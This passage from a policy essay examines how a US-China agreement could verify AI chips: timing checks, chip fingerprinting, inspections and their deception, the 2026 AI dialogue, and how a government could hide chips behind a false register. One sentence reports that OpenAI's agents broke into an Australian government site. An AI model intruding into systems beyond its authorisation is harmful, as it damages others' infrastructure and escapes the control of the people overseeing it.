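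Such a line wouldn't cost much. IAPS estimates that leasing dark fibre (unused cable) costs 100 to 1,500 dollars a mile each month, or roughly 16,000 to 230,000 dollars a month for 250 kilometres. A government with its own carriers could presumably pay less.

Copying the key defeats the timing check. A small computer in Wuhan with a copy could answer at once, however tight the time limit, while the real chip trained a model in another province. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem for this kind of check. A government wouldn't need to extract the key, because the factory could copy it before the chip shipped or certify a spare key.

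In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. A foreign verifier would have to record each chip's fingerprint before China could swap the chip, so it would need someone at the factory, or at least at the delivery.

The verifier could also set each listed chip a calculation that only a real accelerator could finish in time. Testing all 10,000 cards in a data centre at once would stop a few real ones from answering for the rest. Operators would hate this because it interrupts paying work, and it wouldn't detect accelerators missing from the list.

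### Inspectors and their limits

Visits can settle some of what timing can't, but inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men set out dummy servers with real-looking labels and serial numbers in place of machines already smuggled to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors switch machines on and check everyone's credentials. A government could stage a far more convincing deception.

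They also suggest a check that doesn't require anyone to enter a data centre. The American export agency would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Pulling a few cards would be little burden, since one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators already replace about 0.45% of them a year.

This idea might suit a reciprocal deal better than the export controls it came from. Washington could name 50 Ascend cards for Beijing to bring to an agreed office within two days, and the United States could do the same for Nvidia cards that Beijing named. Inspectors could confirm that the cards existed and check them for tampering without learning where they were normally used, so military planners would have less to object to. But Beijing could pass every check while keeping an undeclared cluster, because Washington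 could only name cards that Beijing had declared.

In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities that countries declared, and according to Avellar and Grunewald this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began judging each country as a whole, using a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities. Data centres could copy another nuclear practice, permanent cameras, which inspectors have also used to watch missile-engine test stands.

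Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to do much of the searching for hidden AI sites, as they have done for undeclared nuclear facilities. They may be right that this would strengthen an agreement. But Beijing would have to accept that signing a chip treaty would give American intelligence agencies another reason to look for its data centres, which they presumably do already.

China already admits IAEA inspectors to its civil nuclear sector. A similar split between civilian and military sites for AI would open Alibaba's data centres to inspectors and keep the army's closed. But this split would be harder to maintain, because an army can run its work on rented civilian accelerators without moving them, or take over a commercial data centre in a crisis. An agreement that left out military sites would therefore need evidence of what civilian sites were running, which is the most intrusive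 kind of evidence.

### What Washington and Beijing are actually discussing

On 24 September 2026 a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Follow-up work was to continue through the same trade channel. The ministry, which would handle that work, is also drafting China's export controls on AI technology, so officials who know about chips are at least close to the talks.

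Trump and Xi formalized the dialogue at their Washington summit a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which are nearly identical. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI".

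They left many details open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement defined an "incident", and who would be at each end of the line. The channel could be valuable if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government site. It wouldn't need a register of chips, because the two countries can warn each other without knowing what hardware the other owns.

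The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the next meeting to cover preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because knowing where an army's chips are doesn't show whether an officer approved a strike.

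Bessent mentioned chips in his interview only to say that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. It is unclear whether the two sides discussed chips in the AI dialogue itself, and neither Rediff nor VOA mentions any talk of tracing or verification.

In these exchanges, Chinese officials call for cooperation but don't detail how either side would check the other. Rediff, citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Beijing could hold that position and either accept or refuse inspectors, so the statement is weak evidence of what it would sign.

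Washington isn't eager for a verification treaty either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A reciprocal feature would require Nvidia's chips in Texas to respond to queries from a Chinese verifier, and nothing suggests that Trump's administration would allow it.

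### Does a domestic system make a deal cheaper?

Supporters of the stepping-stone view expect a domestic system to take little extra work to share, and they are partly right, mostly because it would save time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a location module fitted beside the AI chip would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and install on existing chips. If China had already done this for its own purposes, negotiators in a crisis could save up to three years.

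Reusing Beijing's tracing system for foreign verification would save little money. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for timing checks would cost under a million dollars, and the network of timing servers between 2.5 million and 12.5 million dollars a year. At about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the top figure would buy about 340 Ascend 950DT cards. The expensive parts of a reciprocal system are the duplicate processors, special cases and factory observers, which are needed because the two sides don't trust each other. A Chinese system for Chinese officials would leave them out.

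The opposing argument is that a domestic system would let Beijing choose what foreigners saw. If China had a million Ascend chips, it could show Washington a register of 900,000, all with genuine certificates, responding from the right places and available for inspection. The other 100,000 could be spread over 20 sites of 5,000 each. At about a kilowatt per chip, each site would draw 5 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Running at full speed, one site could complete 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in China's own draft export rules, in about 230 days.

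A poorly kept register might be less dangerous to Washington than a very good one that left out some chips, because its gaps would make people suspicious. Hundreds of thousands of valid signatures would make the false picture more convincing, and American officials might then look less hard for the missing chips.

Beijing would have some trouble keeping up the deception, however. Chinese officials would need true figures to pay subsidies, collect tax and plan power supplies, so they would have to keep a second set of books. Many people would know about it, including staff at the data centres, the power companies and Huawei. A foreign verifier could compare the register with electricity use, or with the number of memory stacks Huawei had bought. Memory is a useful check because three foreign firms make most of it, although China's grey-market purchases would make the figures less accurate.

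Beijing could also make its records harder to rewrite without revealing them. Each month it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole register, a short code that would change if any entry changed. If a treaty were signed years later, a verifier could ask to see random entries and check them against the old codes. This wouldn't catch a register that was false from the beginning, but it would make it harder for Beijing to alter an honest one once negotiations had started.

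A log like that could be the most valuable thing a domestic system contributed to a later deal, and it wouldn't require changing the chips. But it would only work if China started it early, because a register begun during the negotiations would look as though Beijing had written it for the Americans. So far, China has no national list of individual chips to take a fingerprint of.
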